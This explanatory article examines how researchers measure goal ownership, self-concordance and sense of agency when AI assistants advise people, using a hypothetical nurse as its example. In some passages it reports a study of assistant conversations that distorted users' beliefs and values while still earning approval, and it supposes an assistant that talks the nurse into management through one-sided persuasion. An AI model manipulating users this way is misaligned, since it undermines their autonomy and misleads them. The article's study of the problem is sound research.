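# Measuring whether AI assistance changes whose goals people pursue

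## What does it mean for a goal to be a person's own?

Goal ownership is the extent to which a goal belongs to the person who pursues it. Psychologists have long studied it in settings where a parent, teacher or employer supplies the goal. People now also ask AI systems about their work, health and relationships, and the answers can affect which goals they choose as well as how they pursue them. Researchers studying this effect have to find out whether a person's goals changed and, if so, whether the new goals are her own.

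Suppose a nurse who has worked on the same hospital ward for twelve years asks an AI assistant to help her plan the coming year. She begins by asking how to fit a wound-care course around her shifts, and an hour later she intends to become a ward manager. These facts don't settle whether the new goal is her own. She may have considered the idea for years and needed to talk it through, or the assistant may have talked her into it.

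### Four facts about the nurse's goal

Four facts bear on whether a goal is a person's own, and each can vary without the others. *Origin* is who first proposed the goal. *Endorsement* is whether the person accepts the reasons for it. *Fit* is whether it matches the person's lasting interests and values. *Control* is who decides what the person does about it, when and how.

Suppose the assistant brought up management, which the nurse had never considered. She thinks about it for a week, discusses the reasons with a colleague and finds them good. The job would let her train junior staff, which she has always enjoyed, and she picks the courses and the timing herself. Only the initial idea came from outside her, and most people would call this good advice. Self-determination theory is a theory of motivation that separates acting for reasons one accepts from acting under pressure. *Optimized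 but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory does not require a goal to start with the self. A person can come to endorse a goal that came from outside, a process psychologists call internalization.

Endorsement can be missing even when the goal was the nurse's own idea. In this version, she brought up moving into management herself, the work would suit her, and she makes every decision about it. But she is applying because the conversation left her ashamed of staying in her current job. If a friend told her that shame is a poor reason to change jobs, she would agree.

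A person can also come up with a goal herself, agree with it, and still be badly suited to it. Suppose the nurse thinks of moving into management, likes the pay and regular hours, and handles her own application. But she has stayed in nursing for the contact with patients, and the new job consists of budgets and rotas. She would probably find this mismatch hard to notice at the time, because her reasons are real and the decision was hers.

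A person may also lose control of a goal that is otherwise entirely her own. For example, a woman may have wanted to run a ward for years, for reasons she stands by, and she would be happy doing it. But an AI assistant chooses the course, writes the application and works out when she should tell her supervisor, and she sends each message without changing it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with an AI assistant, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) distinguish three related failures. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, or press them to rank economic needs above the forest when their own values rank it higher. It might also draft a public comment that misstates the person's views, even though they see the forest correctly and value it. False belief is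 not one of the four facts, but it is relevant to endorsement. If the assistant overstated a manager's salary, the nurse accepts a false reason. Philosophical accounts of autonomy differ over whether such acceptance should count.

### The feeling that a goal is "mine"

*Psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is "mine", is distinct from all four facts. Chi and colleagues, following earlier work on possessions and jobs, trace that feeling to controlling the thing, investing oneself in it and knowing it well. Someone who thinks up a goal and works out the steps will usually have done all three, so the feeling often accompanies the facts, but not always.

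Research on the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world, offers a model for keeping the two apart. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) distinguishes this experience from the objective facts about who did what, and from the judgements people make about those facts. The experience can be wrong in either direction, since a person may feel that she did something she did not do, or do something and feel no responsibility for the result. A court's verdict is a judgement of agency from outside, and it can contradict what the defendant reports.

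Haggard writes about actions and their outcomes, so applying this to goals is an analogy, but it is easy to imagine people making similar errors about their goals. By summer, the nurse may feel sure that she always planned to go into management, even though the transcript shows the assistant suggesting it. Or she may bring up the idea herself, see the assistant restate it in the language of a personnel department, and feel that it is no longer hers. Chi and colleagues allow for this second error when they note that a goal can express a person's interests in its content and still feel imposed in its form.

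### Goals, plans, preferences and values

*On Having a Goal* quotes Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal as a mental representation of something in the future, combined with a commitment to approach or avoid it. The commitment separates a goal from a daydream. A plan is the set of steps a person means to take towards the goal. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard that defines usability, similarly treats goals as independent of the means of achieving them. An assistant changes the nurse's plan if it rearranges her courses, and her goal if it moves her from wound care to management.

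However, whether a person's goal has changed depends on which level of goal is examined. If the nurse wanted the wound-care course to improve care on her ward, and wants to be a manager for the same reason, then her higher goal is the same and only the means have changed. Researchers therefore have to specify which level of goal they are tracking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y", as when the nurse prefers day shifts to nights. Values are broader. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes them as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance. If the nurse learns that managers don't work nights, she may come to prefer management while her values stay the same. A shift in her *value priorities*,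 the relative importance she gives to different values when she makes a judgement, would be a deeper change.

A promotion could conflict with such priorities. In Schwartz's theory, the values of power and achievement conflict with benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others. He adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when they have to choose between them. A nurse who has never had to weigh advancement against time with patients may have no settled answer when a questionnaire asks about her priorities.

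### From a concept to a number

To operationalize a concept is to turn it into a procedure that yields measurements. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels, which can be applied to the fit between a goal and a person. The background concept is everything people might mean when they say that a goal suits someone. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, such as how well a goal matches the interests a person has held for five years. The instrument might be a questionnaire with its scoring rule, and the measurement is the score it gives for one nurse on one day.

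Wallach and colleagues want to separate disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. This distinction is important for goal ownership. Suppose a month of conversations shifts the nurse's values towards achievement. Researchers who define fit by her present values will conclude that management suits her, while those who use her January values will find a mismatch. A better questionnaire would not settle this, because they disagree about the definition of fit.

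Instruments can also fail to separate fit from endorsement. Psychologists often measure fit as *self-concordance*, the degree to which a goal expresses a person's lasting interests and values, and they usually score it from the person's stated reasons. *Why do people set more self concordant goals* describes the usual contrast between fit with underlying values and interests and motives such as pleasing people, gaining rewards, obligation, guilt or shame. Because this contrast covers both endorsement and fit, the nurse who applies out of shame and the nurse who applies for the pay could get similar scores for quite different reasons.

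An instrument needs to be reliable and valid. Reliability is consistency, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links to random error. If the nurse scores 6 out of 7 for endorsement on Monday and 3 on Thursday, and nothing happened in between, the instrument is unreliable. When raters label conversations, reliability includes agreement between them. Validity is whether the scores capture the concept, and systematic error reduces it. *SPHERE* (2025) notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, the nurse might score 6 every time because she likes to sound decisive.

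Validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores rather than to the test itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes this point from the psychologist Samuel Messick, along with two threats to validity. First, a measure may leave out part of the concept, as a study would if it asked only whether a goal feels "mine" and reported the answers as goal ownership. Second, scores may depend on something irrelevant, as they would if people rated a goal more highly because the assistant had phrased it well.

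Researchers cannot observe fit and endorsement directly, so they have to check their measures indirectly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses theory to predict what a measure should correlate with and what it should be distinct from. For example, a fit score might be expected to correlate with long-standing interests, and it should reflect more than the person's mood that day. No single check is enough, but each one rules out some candidate measures.

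### Reading an effect size

Studies of goal ownership use different scales, so a raw difference of one point means little by itself. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that a *d* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation, whatever the original scale.

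Chi and colleagues had adults rate their feeling of ownership over a set of personal goals from 1 to 7. People who had written their own goals averaged 6.22 (standard deviation 0.86), while people who had received goals written by an AI averaged 4.19 (standard deviation 1.90). Dividing the 2.03-point gap by 1.47, the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations, gives a *d* of 1.38.

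The two groups differ a lot in spread, and Lakens recommends Glass's Δ for such cases, a variant that divides by the standard deviation of only one group. For the same gap, Glass's Δ is about 2.4 with the self-writers' standard deviation and 1.1 with the other group's. The gap is large either way, but the second decimal of 1.38 is not very meaningful.

Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Jacob Cohen, who proposed these benchmarks, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. It also notes that a small effect that recurs often can add up to more than a large, rare one, which is relevant to a tool that people consult every day. The size of *d* doesn't indicate whether a measure is valid, so a large effect on a poor measure of endorsement is still a poor guide to endorsement.

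### Why quality, speed and satisfaction miss a change of goals

Evaluations of AI assistance usually measure output quality, time taken and user satisfaction. These correspond roughly to effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, the components of usability in the ISO standard, which concerns how well people can use a system to achieve "specified goals". Someone therefore has to specify the goal before scoring can start. The nurse's session was a success by the goal she left with, since she had a strong application plan in an hour, but a failure by the goal she came with, since she still has no place on the wound-care course. Neither score would show that she had changed her mind. To detect that, an evaluator would have to record her goals before and after the session and compare them.

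Satisfaction can also fail to show that an AI has pushed people off course, although it looks more promising because they might be expected to complain. The standard defines satisfaction by the user's needs and expectations, and a conversation can change both. Sharma and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where the transcript contained signs that a distorted value judgement or action had occurred, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. This evidence suggests that dissatisfaction mostly reflects changes people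 have already noticed and disliked.

Each of the four facts needs its own evidence. Evidence of a goal's origin can include tests of *source memory*, a person's memory of where an idea came from. These tests measure what she believes about the origin, so researchers need a record to check her answers against.

| Fact | Kind of measure that bears on it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Goals on file from before the conversation; the transcript; source-memory tests | An idea she already had and never mentioned |
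| Endorsement | Questions about her reasons, repeated after time to reflect | Reasons that rest on false information |
| Fit | Earlier measures of her interests and values, set beside the new goal; self-concordance scores | A mismatch, if the values on file were never really hers |
| Control | A record of who made each decision; sense-of-agency measures for the experience | Decisions she approved without considering them |

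## How do psychologists score whether a goal fits the person pursuing it?

Psychologists usually score how well a goal fits a person by asking why she pursues it. The method comes from self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory holds that a person's reasons for pursuing a goal affect how well she performs and how she feels. An older approach that Deci and Ryan (2000) describe predicts both from only how much she values the goal and how attainable she thinks it is. For example, one nurse may take a wound-care course because the subject interests her, and another because her supervisor keeps asking. Self-determination theory predicts that the interested nurse will keep working at it for longer and get more out of it.

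### The range of reasons

The first versions of the theory contrasted intrinsic motivation (interest in an activity for its own sake) with extrinsic motivation (the pursuit of rewards or the avoidance of punishment). Early research suggested that rewards can weaken intrinsic interest. As Sheldon and Kasser (2001) recount in *Goals, Congruence, and Positive Well-Being*, people who solve puzzles for a reward are less likely to return to them afterwards.

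Two categories turned out to be too few, because people do many unpleasant things willingly. Sheldon and Kasser give the example of a man changing his baby's nappy. If he does it only because his wife will scold him otherwise, his reason is *external*. If he does it only because he would feel bad about himself otherwise, his reason is *introjected*. If he does it because he cares about the baby and believes in hygiene, his reason is *identified*. He would have an *intrinsic* reason only if he found the task interesting or enjoyable. Some versions of the theory add an *integrated* reason between identified and intrinsic, for values that a person has fitted together with their other commitments. The questionnaires described below leave it out.

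Psychologists call identified and intrinsic reasons *autonomous*, and external and introjected reasons *controlled*. Guilt counts as controlled even when nobody else is pressuring the person. Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, illustrate this with the tennis player Andre Agassi, whose father coached him from early childhood and demanded perfection. Agassi wrote that his father's voice had become his own, and that he could now torture himself without help. He felt empty when he became world number one. In the theory's terms, he had taken in his father's demand without accepting the reasons for it.

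### How a goal from outside becomes a person's own

A person's reason for doing something can change from external to identified through a process called internalization. A father who starts changing nappies to avoid a scolding may come to care about hygiene, and Sheldon and Kasser then regard his behaviour as fully internalized and self-determined. They hope people can also internalize voting and jury duty, which societies need people to do but few people enjoy. Almost all such tasks begin as somebody else's idea, so if goals had to originate with the person, most of adult life would count as coerced.

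Sheldon and Kasser also found signs of internalization in a study of Missouri adults aged 18 to 85. Older people pursued their goals less out of guilt and more out of conviction than younger people, while the two groups differed little in external and intrinsic reasons. This would make sense if people slowly come to accept the demands they grew up with, but because the study compared age groups, the results could also reflect a difference between generations.

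Sheldon and Kasser point out that even goals people write down for themselves are self-determined only "in a nominal sense", and people may feel no ownership of them. A goal from someone else can also score well. In *Matches between assigned goal-types and both implicit and explicit motive dispositions predict goal self-concordance*, Sheldon, Prentice and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly participants needed achievement and closeness to other people, partly through stories the participants wrote about pictures, and then assigned them types of goal. Participants gave more self-concordant reasons for an assigned goal when it matched their needs. The score can therefore reflect fit even when the person had no part in proposing the goal, which makes it useful for studying goals that an AI suggests.

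### The needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness

In self-determination theory, people thrive when they satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that they act by choice), competence (feeling effective), and relatedness (feeling connected to others). *Why do people set more self concordant goals* emphasizes that satisfying these needs depends both on how other people behave and on how someone perceives her surroundings. A nurse might therefore satisfy her need for autonomy at home but not on the ward.

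Researchers usually measure need satisfaction by asking people how far they agree with statements about their experience. For example, *Goal Striving, Goal Attainment, and Well-Being* (Smith, Ntoumanis and Duda, 2007) asked 210 British athletes to rate six statements about autonomy, six about competence and five about relatedness on a scale from 1 to 7. More recent studies also measure *need frustration*, because feeling controlled or rejected is worse than lacking choice or company.

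Need satisfaction concerns how someone's life is going, while self-concordance concerns why she pursues a particular goal. The theory predicts that people who pursue self-concordant goals will have more need-satisfying experiences along the way.

### From four ratings to one score

To score self-concordance, researchers first ask participants to list their goals. Sheldon and Kasser describe lists of 5 to 15 goals, with little guidance about what to include, so that the goals are the participants' own and not items from a researcher's menu. Participants then rate how far each of four reasons explains why they pursue each goal. Horvát, Dávid and colleagues (2023), in *Improving disease management of patients with inflammatory bowel disease*, used these statements with hospital patients who had goals such as giving up smoking:

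| Reason | "One of the reasons I am pursuing this goal is because..." | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| External | "somebody else wants me to" | Controlled motives |
| Introjected | "I would feel ashamed, guilty, or anxious if I did not" | Controlled motives |
| Identified | "I really believe that it is an important goal to have" | Autonomous motives |
| Intrinsic | "of the fun and enjoyment which the goal will provide" | Autonomous motives |

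The researchers then subtract the controlled ratings from the autonomous ones:

self-concordance = (identified + intrinsic) − (external + introjected)

If participants listed several goals, the researchers average the scores. With ratings from 1 to 5, scores run from (1 + 1) − (5 + 5) = −8 to +8. With ratings from 1 to 7, they run from −12 to +12. Ratings from 1 to *k* give scores from −2(*k* − 1) to +2(*k* − 1), so a score of +4 is a smaller share of the maximum on a longer scale. Some researchers also average the ratings within each pair instead of adding them, which halves the range.

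The reliability of the score is hard to check when a study concerns only one goal. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic based on how closely the items in a scale agree. Horvát and colleagues, who scored one goal per patient, judged that alpha does not apply to this kind of composite. The four reasons are supposed to differ, so disagreement between them does not indicate error. A study of one goal that an AI has influenced would have the same difficulty, and researchers would need to repeat the questions after a short interval to see how much the answers change.

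### A higher score from weaker motives

Suppose researchers ask the nurse to rate her main goal for the year on a scale from 1 to 7, once before she talks to an AI assistant and once after. Before, her goal is to take the wound-care course. She believes in it and expects to enjoy it a fair amount, but she feels guilty because all her colleagues have already taken it. Afterwards, her goal is to become a ward manager.

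| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Introjected | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Identified | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Intrinsic | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Autonomous total | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Controlled total | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Self-concordance | +3 | +4 | +1 |

The new goal scores slightly higher for fit, even though she believes in it less than the old one and expects to enjoy it less. The score rose only because her guilt and the outside pressure fell by more than her conviction and enjoyment did. Losing the guilt may well be good for her, but it isn't evidence that she wants to be a manager.

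If the nurse's enjoyment rating had risen from 4 to 5 and the other three ratings had stayed the same, her score would also have been (6 + 5) − (2 + 5) = +4. An evaluator who saw only the self-concordance score could not tell whether she had become more or less enthusiastic about her goal.

The same problem arises with a single measurement. Someone who rates all four reasons 7 is in serious conflict, and someone who rates them all 1 has hardly any reason to pursue the goal, yet both score zero. This matters because people with strong autonomous motives don't reliably have weak controlled ones. Sezer and colleagues pooled 76 estimates of the correlation between the two and found that it was practically zero, which means that knowing one gives almost no help in predicting the other. Researchers should therefore report the autonomous and controlled totals separately, and preferably all four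 ratings, since guilt and outside pressure can also move in different directions.

### Three groups of students

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, proposed the model that most later research has tested. They claimed that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and so are more likely to attain them. They also claimed that attaining these goals increases well-being more than attaining other goals does, because pursuing them gives people more experiences of autonomy, competence and relatedness.

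They tested the model on three groups of American students, each followed for a semester. In Study 1, 169 students listed ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life and rated the four reasons from 1 to 9. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, their self-concordance scores correlated with well-being at 0.29 at the start of the semester and 0.19 three months later. After the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and progress on the goals, self-concordance predicted change in well-being only in combination with attainment, as the model's second claim implies. The effect was small (a standardized coefficient of 0.11).

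Study 2 examined the needs but not goals. On three occasions, 152 students listed the activities that had taken up most of their previous day and rated their reasons for doing them. Autonomy in these activities had a correlation of 0.47 with well-being at the end of the semester, according to the World Database of Happiness. Autonomy still predicted well-being after adjusting for well-being at the start and for the other two needs.

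In Study 3, 73 students rated their reasons for a few semester goals and reported on their daily activities eight times. According to the World Database of Happiness, self-concordance correlated with well-being at 0.29 at the start and 0.39 at the end, and it predicted the change in well-being even after adjustment for attainment. Sheldon and Elliot also tested whether attainment affected well-being through need satisfaction. The test statistic was 1.98, so in this small sample the result barely passed the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

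In *Attaining Personal Goals*, Koestner, Lekes and colleagues (2002) calculated Cohen's *d* for the link between self-concordance and progress as 0.41 in Study 1 and 0.69 in Study 3, equivalent to correlations of about 0.20 and 0.33. They pooled these with five other results, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and got an average *d* of 0.37. All seven results came from Sheldon and his collaborators, but Koestner and colleagues then found the same association in two studies of their own, one on students' weekend plans and one on New Year's resolutions.

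Nearly all of this evidence comes from the students' own reports. Study 1 measured effort by asking "How hard are you trying in pursuing this striving?" and attainment by asking "How well are you doing?" Students who view their goals favorably might rate their effort, attainment and enjoyment highly. The measures of need satisfaction overlap even more closely with self-concordance, because Sheldon and Elliot scored autonomy in daily activities using the same four reasons and the same subtraction as they used for goals. Some of the association between self-concordance and need satisfaction could therefore come from students' habits in answering these particular questions.

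### The 2024 meta-analysis

Sezer and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2022 and combined the results of 118 studies from 77 articles. They kept the studies that reported a single self-concordance score (10,289 participants) apart from those that reported autonomous and controlled motives separately (39,470 participants).

In the studies with a single score, self-concordance correlated at 0.29 with effort, commitment and similar responses to a goal, 0.26 with progress, 0.46 with need satisfaction and 0.39 with well-being. A correlation of 0.26 means that self-concordance accounts for about 7% of the variation in progress. That correlation is respectable for a four-item questionnaire, but many people still make good progress on goals that don't suit them.

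The studies that separated the components give a more detailed picture:

| Correlation with | Autonomous motives | Controlled motives |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, commitment and similar responses | 0.38 | about 0 |
| Ambivalence, disengagement and similar responses | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Progress | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Need satisfaction | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Well-being | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Ill-being, such as symptoms of depression | −0.10 | 0.28 |

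People with strong autonomous motives tend to try harder and make more progress toward their goals. Strong controlled motives are not, on average, associated with less progress, but people who have them are more ambivalent about their goals and feel worse. A study that reported only the combined score would miss this difference.

Subtracting controlled motives from autonomous ones can even make the score a worse predictor. If the two are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the score's correlation with an outcome is the autonomous correlation minus the controlled one, divided by the square root of 2. For progress, this gives (0.28 + 0.02) / 1.41, or about 0.21, which is less than the 0.28 for autonomous motives alone. Controlled motives are almost uncorrelated with progress, so subtracting them mostly adds noise.

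The meta-analysis is good evidence for the associations in Sheldon and Elliot's first claim and much weaker evidence for their second. Sezer and colleagues found only five studies of whether attaining a self-concordant goal brings extra benefit. Sheldon and Elliot's own two results were positive, but later ones were mixed, and one unpublished study had the opposite result. The pooled figures also average over large differences between studies. For self-concordance and effort, Sezer and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.08 to 0.77.

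None of this establishes that self-concordance causes progress or well-being, because researchers have mostly measured people's reasons and rarely tried to change them. Happier people may choose goals that suit them better, or may just describe their goals more cheerfully. Koestner and colleagues cite evidence from first-year students that the influence runs in both directions. In a single survey by Horvát and colleagues, patients with more self-concordant health goals were less anxious (a correlation of −0.46), but the data fit equally well with a model in which self-concordance reduces anxiety and one in which anxiety makes goals less self-concordant. If an AI conversation put the nurse in a good mood, her score might go up for that reason alone.

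Researchers know a fair amount about what self-concordance predicts for goals people already had, but much less about what it predicts for goals they have just been given. This gap also matters for AI advice. Someone other than the participant chose the goal in only 13 of the studies that Sezer and colleagues counted.

### Could a persuasive adviser raise the score?

Researchers who use this method infer fit from the reasons a person gives for pursuing a goal, without comparing the goal with any independent record of the person's interests. Suppose that before the conversation the nurse rates her reasons for going into management as external 1, introjected 4, identified 3 and intrinsic 3, for a score of +1. The assistant then tells her that wards badly need managers like her, describes the pleasures of running a team, and assures her that nobody should feel guilty about staying put. An hour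 later her ratings are 1, 2, 5 and 5, and her score is +7. Reporting the two components separately would not reveal the problem this time, because both have moved in the favourable direction. But she has spent twelve years in nursing for the contact with patients, and the conversation has not changed what managers do all day.

The wording of the items makes this easier. If she hasn't started on a goal, she can only predict the fun and enjoyment it "will provide", and an enthusiastic adviser can inflate that prediction. For the external item, she rates whether "somebody else" wants her to pursue the goal. She may not think of an AI as somebody, or as wanting anything, and so give the lowest rating however hard it pushed. She would give the same rating if she misremembered the AI's suggestion as her own idea. These concerns are practical because researchers have already scored self-concordance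 after AI coaching.

Sheldon (2014), in *Becoming Oneself*, argues that people are typically unaware of their implicit motivations and may therefore choose goals that serve them badly. He treats choosing a self-concordant goal as a difficult skill of self-perception. If he is right, someone who lacks the skill could sincerely report her reasons for pursuing a goal and still be wrong about whether it suits her.

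Some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect more than what people have recently told themselves. Koestner and colleagues mention research in which peers' reports agreed with students' own ratings of self-concordance, and the ratings predict progress months later. The experiment with assigned goals also supports this. But nobody in these studies was trying to talk the participants into a goal. A questionnaire that tracks fit fairly well under ordinary conditions may track it poorly just after an hour of persuasion.

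A self-determination theorist could reply that the nurse's new ratings may be a case of internalization, since she heard reasons she had not considered and found them convincing. Under the theory, a goal can come from someone else, and what matters is how the adviser influenced her. Smith and colleagues use the term *autonomy support* for when an authority figure takes the other person's perspective, acknowledges her feelings, and gives her relevant information and real choices with little pressure. Athletes who saw their coaches as supporting their autonomy had more autonomous motives for their goals. In the meta-analysis, supportive settings and helpful personal traits such as resilience together correlated at 0.29 with autonomous motives. The theory also implies that the effects of pressure will eventually be visible, because people who pursue a goal for controlled reasons may begin with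 as much effort as anyone else but are less likely to keep it up.

This reply works well against a bully but less well against a charming adviser who tells a one-sided story. Researchers usually measure autonomy support by asking the person who receives it. Smith and colleagues had athletes rate statements about their coaches, such as whether the coach made sure they understood "the goals of my involvement". A nurse who enjoyed her conversation would probably rate the assistant highly. But an adviser who left out the budgets and rotas did not provide the relevant information that the definition requires, however supportive he seemed. Someone reading the transcript could notice the omission when the nurse could not, so outside ratings of the conversation are a useful check on both scores. Rating scales cannot settle the philosophical question of whether endorsement that comes from skilful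 persuasion should count as her own.

Smith and colleagues report a related suggestion from Sheldon, that "goal self-determination" may be a better name for the score than self-concordance when researchers study goals within a particular setting, such as a sports team. There, a person's reasons may reflect how a coach treats her as well as her skill in choosing goals that suit her. A conversation with an AI assistant is also such a setting, so a score taken at the end partly measures how the assistant behaved. Researchers interested in fit would do better to ask about the nurse's interests before she opens the conversation, and to repeat the enjoyment question once she has drawn up a few rotas.

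## What does the feeling of being in control show?

Self-concordance scores depend on the reasons people give, and a persuasive adviser can change those reasons. An indirect measure from research on the sense of agency would be harder to influence. Participants judge how much time passed between an action and its result, and researchers infer from the errors how much control the participants felt. If this worked for goals, it might show whether the nurse felt in charge of her move into management without anyone asking her. However, researchers developed the method for key presses, and experiments with computer partners have cast doubt on what it measures.

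### Feeling and judgement

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is a background experience that comes with acting, before any reflection. People tend to notice it only when it falters, for example when they press a light switch and the room stays dark. The judgement is a conclusion they reach afterwards about who or what caused a result.

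Researchers measure the judgement of being in control by asking people how much control they had, usually on a rating scale. People can base their answers on anything they know about the situation, including what others have told them. To measure the feeling of being in control, most researchers use *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were.

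### How intentional binding works

Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported intentional binding in 2002. When people press a key that causes a tone, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier. When the movement is involuntary, they tend to perceive the interval between the movement and the tone as longer than it was. Researchers therefore treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

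In the clock procedure, participants watch a hand rotate around a clock face and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Suppose the tone follows the press by 500 milliseconds (ms), and a participant reports the press 20 ms later and the tone 40 ms earlier than she does when each event happens alone. Her perceived interval shrinks to 500 − 20 − 40 = 440 ms.

In the other procedure, participants estimate the interval directly. If the same participant judges the 500 ms delay as 440 ms, then:

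error = estimated interval − actual interval = 440 − 500 = −60 ms

A negative error indicates binding. This procedure doesn't show how much of the error comes from the press and how much from the tone, but it is quicker and lets participants look at something other than a clock.

In Coyle's (2013) *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, 19 participants perceived a 250 ms delay as about 207 ms on average when they pressed a button and 141 ms when they tapped their own arm. Coyle concludes that people feel more in control when they use their skin as an input device. But Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) point out in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* that the tapped arm also supplies extra sensory signals, which might strengthen binding.

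An error of −60 ms means little without a comparison, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. If the participant just listens to two tones 500 ms apart and judges the gap as 470 ms, then her action can explain only 30 of the 60 ms.

Limerick and colleagues recommend binding for actions whose results follow within a second, and warn that it may not suit much longer interactions. The nurse will wait months to find out whether she will become a manager, so binding could at most measure how much control she felt when she pressed "send" on her application.

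### Giving a computer an instruction

Early results suggested that researchers could use binding to detect when a computer was helping too much. Coyle describes an experiment in which participants used a mouse to hit targets on a screen while software pulled the cursor towards the targets with varying strength. Binding stayed largely intact when the software helped a little, but weakened when the help passed a certain level, even though the software had correctly identified what participants wanted to do and helped them do it.

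Didion and colleagues studied a situation closer to using an AI assistant, in which a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. After each trial, participants estimated one of the three intervals.

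The 35 participants whose data the researchers analysed underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, which is the usual binding effect. They made no reliable error in estimating the time between the beep and the voice, and they overestimated the time between the voice and the movement.

The second experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, turned the task into a game in which participants moved a ghost left or right to collect points. The voice now responded directly to the key press. Participants showed binding for the voice, perceiving it as closer to their key press than it was, with an average error of −42 ms after adjustment for the length of the interval. They did not show binding for the final outcome, the ghost's movement, where the average error for the interval after the voice was +31 ms and not significantly different from zero.

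Choosing the direction made no detectable difference to binding in either experiment, but it made a large difference to participants' judgements. In the second experiment, they also rated, from 0 to 4, the extent to which they had caused the ghost to move. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ratings when the computer had, whether they won or lost points.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not have an immediate feeling of agency over the final results of their instructions, so designers should encourage them to reflect on their responsibility. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks, because the last interval in each experiment began with the computer's voice, while binding normally concerns the interval after a person's own action. The results show that people did not treat the computer's speech as their own action. But neither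 experiment asked participants to estimate the time from their key press to the movement, so they may still have felt some connection between their key press and the outcome.

### A partner called Bobby

In the ghost game, participants' ratings changed while binding stayed the same. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) found that the two can even move in opposite directions. Participants tried to stop a growing circle as late as possible before it turned red. They worked sometimes alone and sometimes with "Bobby", an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stepped in on 30% of trials. In a second experiment, Bobby sometimes only watched.

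The researchers analysed trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves. A tone sounded when they stopped it, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down a key to reproduce this interval, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The table shows the average rating and the average reproduced interval as a share of the actual interval. A lower share means stronger binding.

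| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control, experiment 1 (123 people) | 68.7 | not tested | 63.5 |
| Rated control, experiment 2 (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced share of interval, experiment 1 | 0.98 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Reproduced share of interval, experiment 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could also act, participants rated their control lower but showed stronger binding. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect shared responsibility, with people taking less credit for stopping the circle if someone else could have stopped it. They suggest that binding was stronger because stopping the circle was more of a choice. A participant working alone had to act to avoid the worst result, whereas one working with Bobby could have left it to him.

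The drop in ratings is better established than the increase in binding. The differences in binding between working alone and working with Bobby were small (Cohen's *d* of 0.24 and 0.28), and the researchers describe the evidence from their first experiment as anecdotal. In the second experiment, binding was not reliably stronger when Bobby could act than when he only watched.

### Binding when a computer moves a person's hand

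Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested a much more forceful partner. Students held a motorized arm that moved a cursor and used it to press virtual buttons. Each press caused a tone 300, 500 or 700 ms later. In one condition, a student controlled the cursor alone. In another, two students controlled it together and could feel each other's pull. In a third, a computer picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand through the movement.

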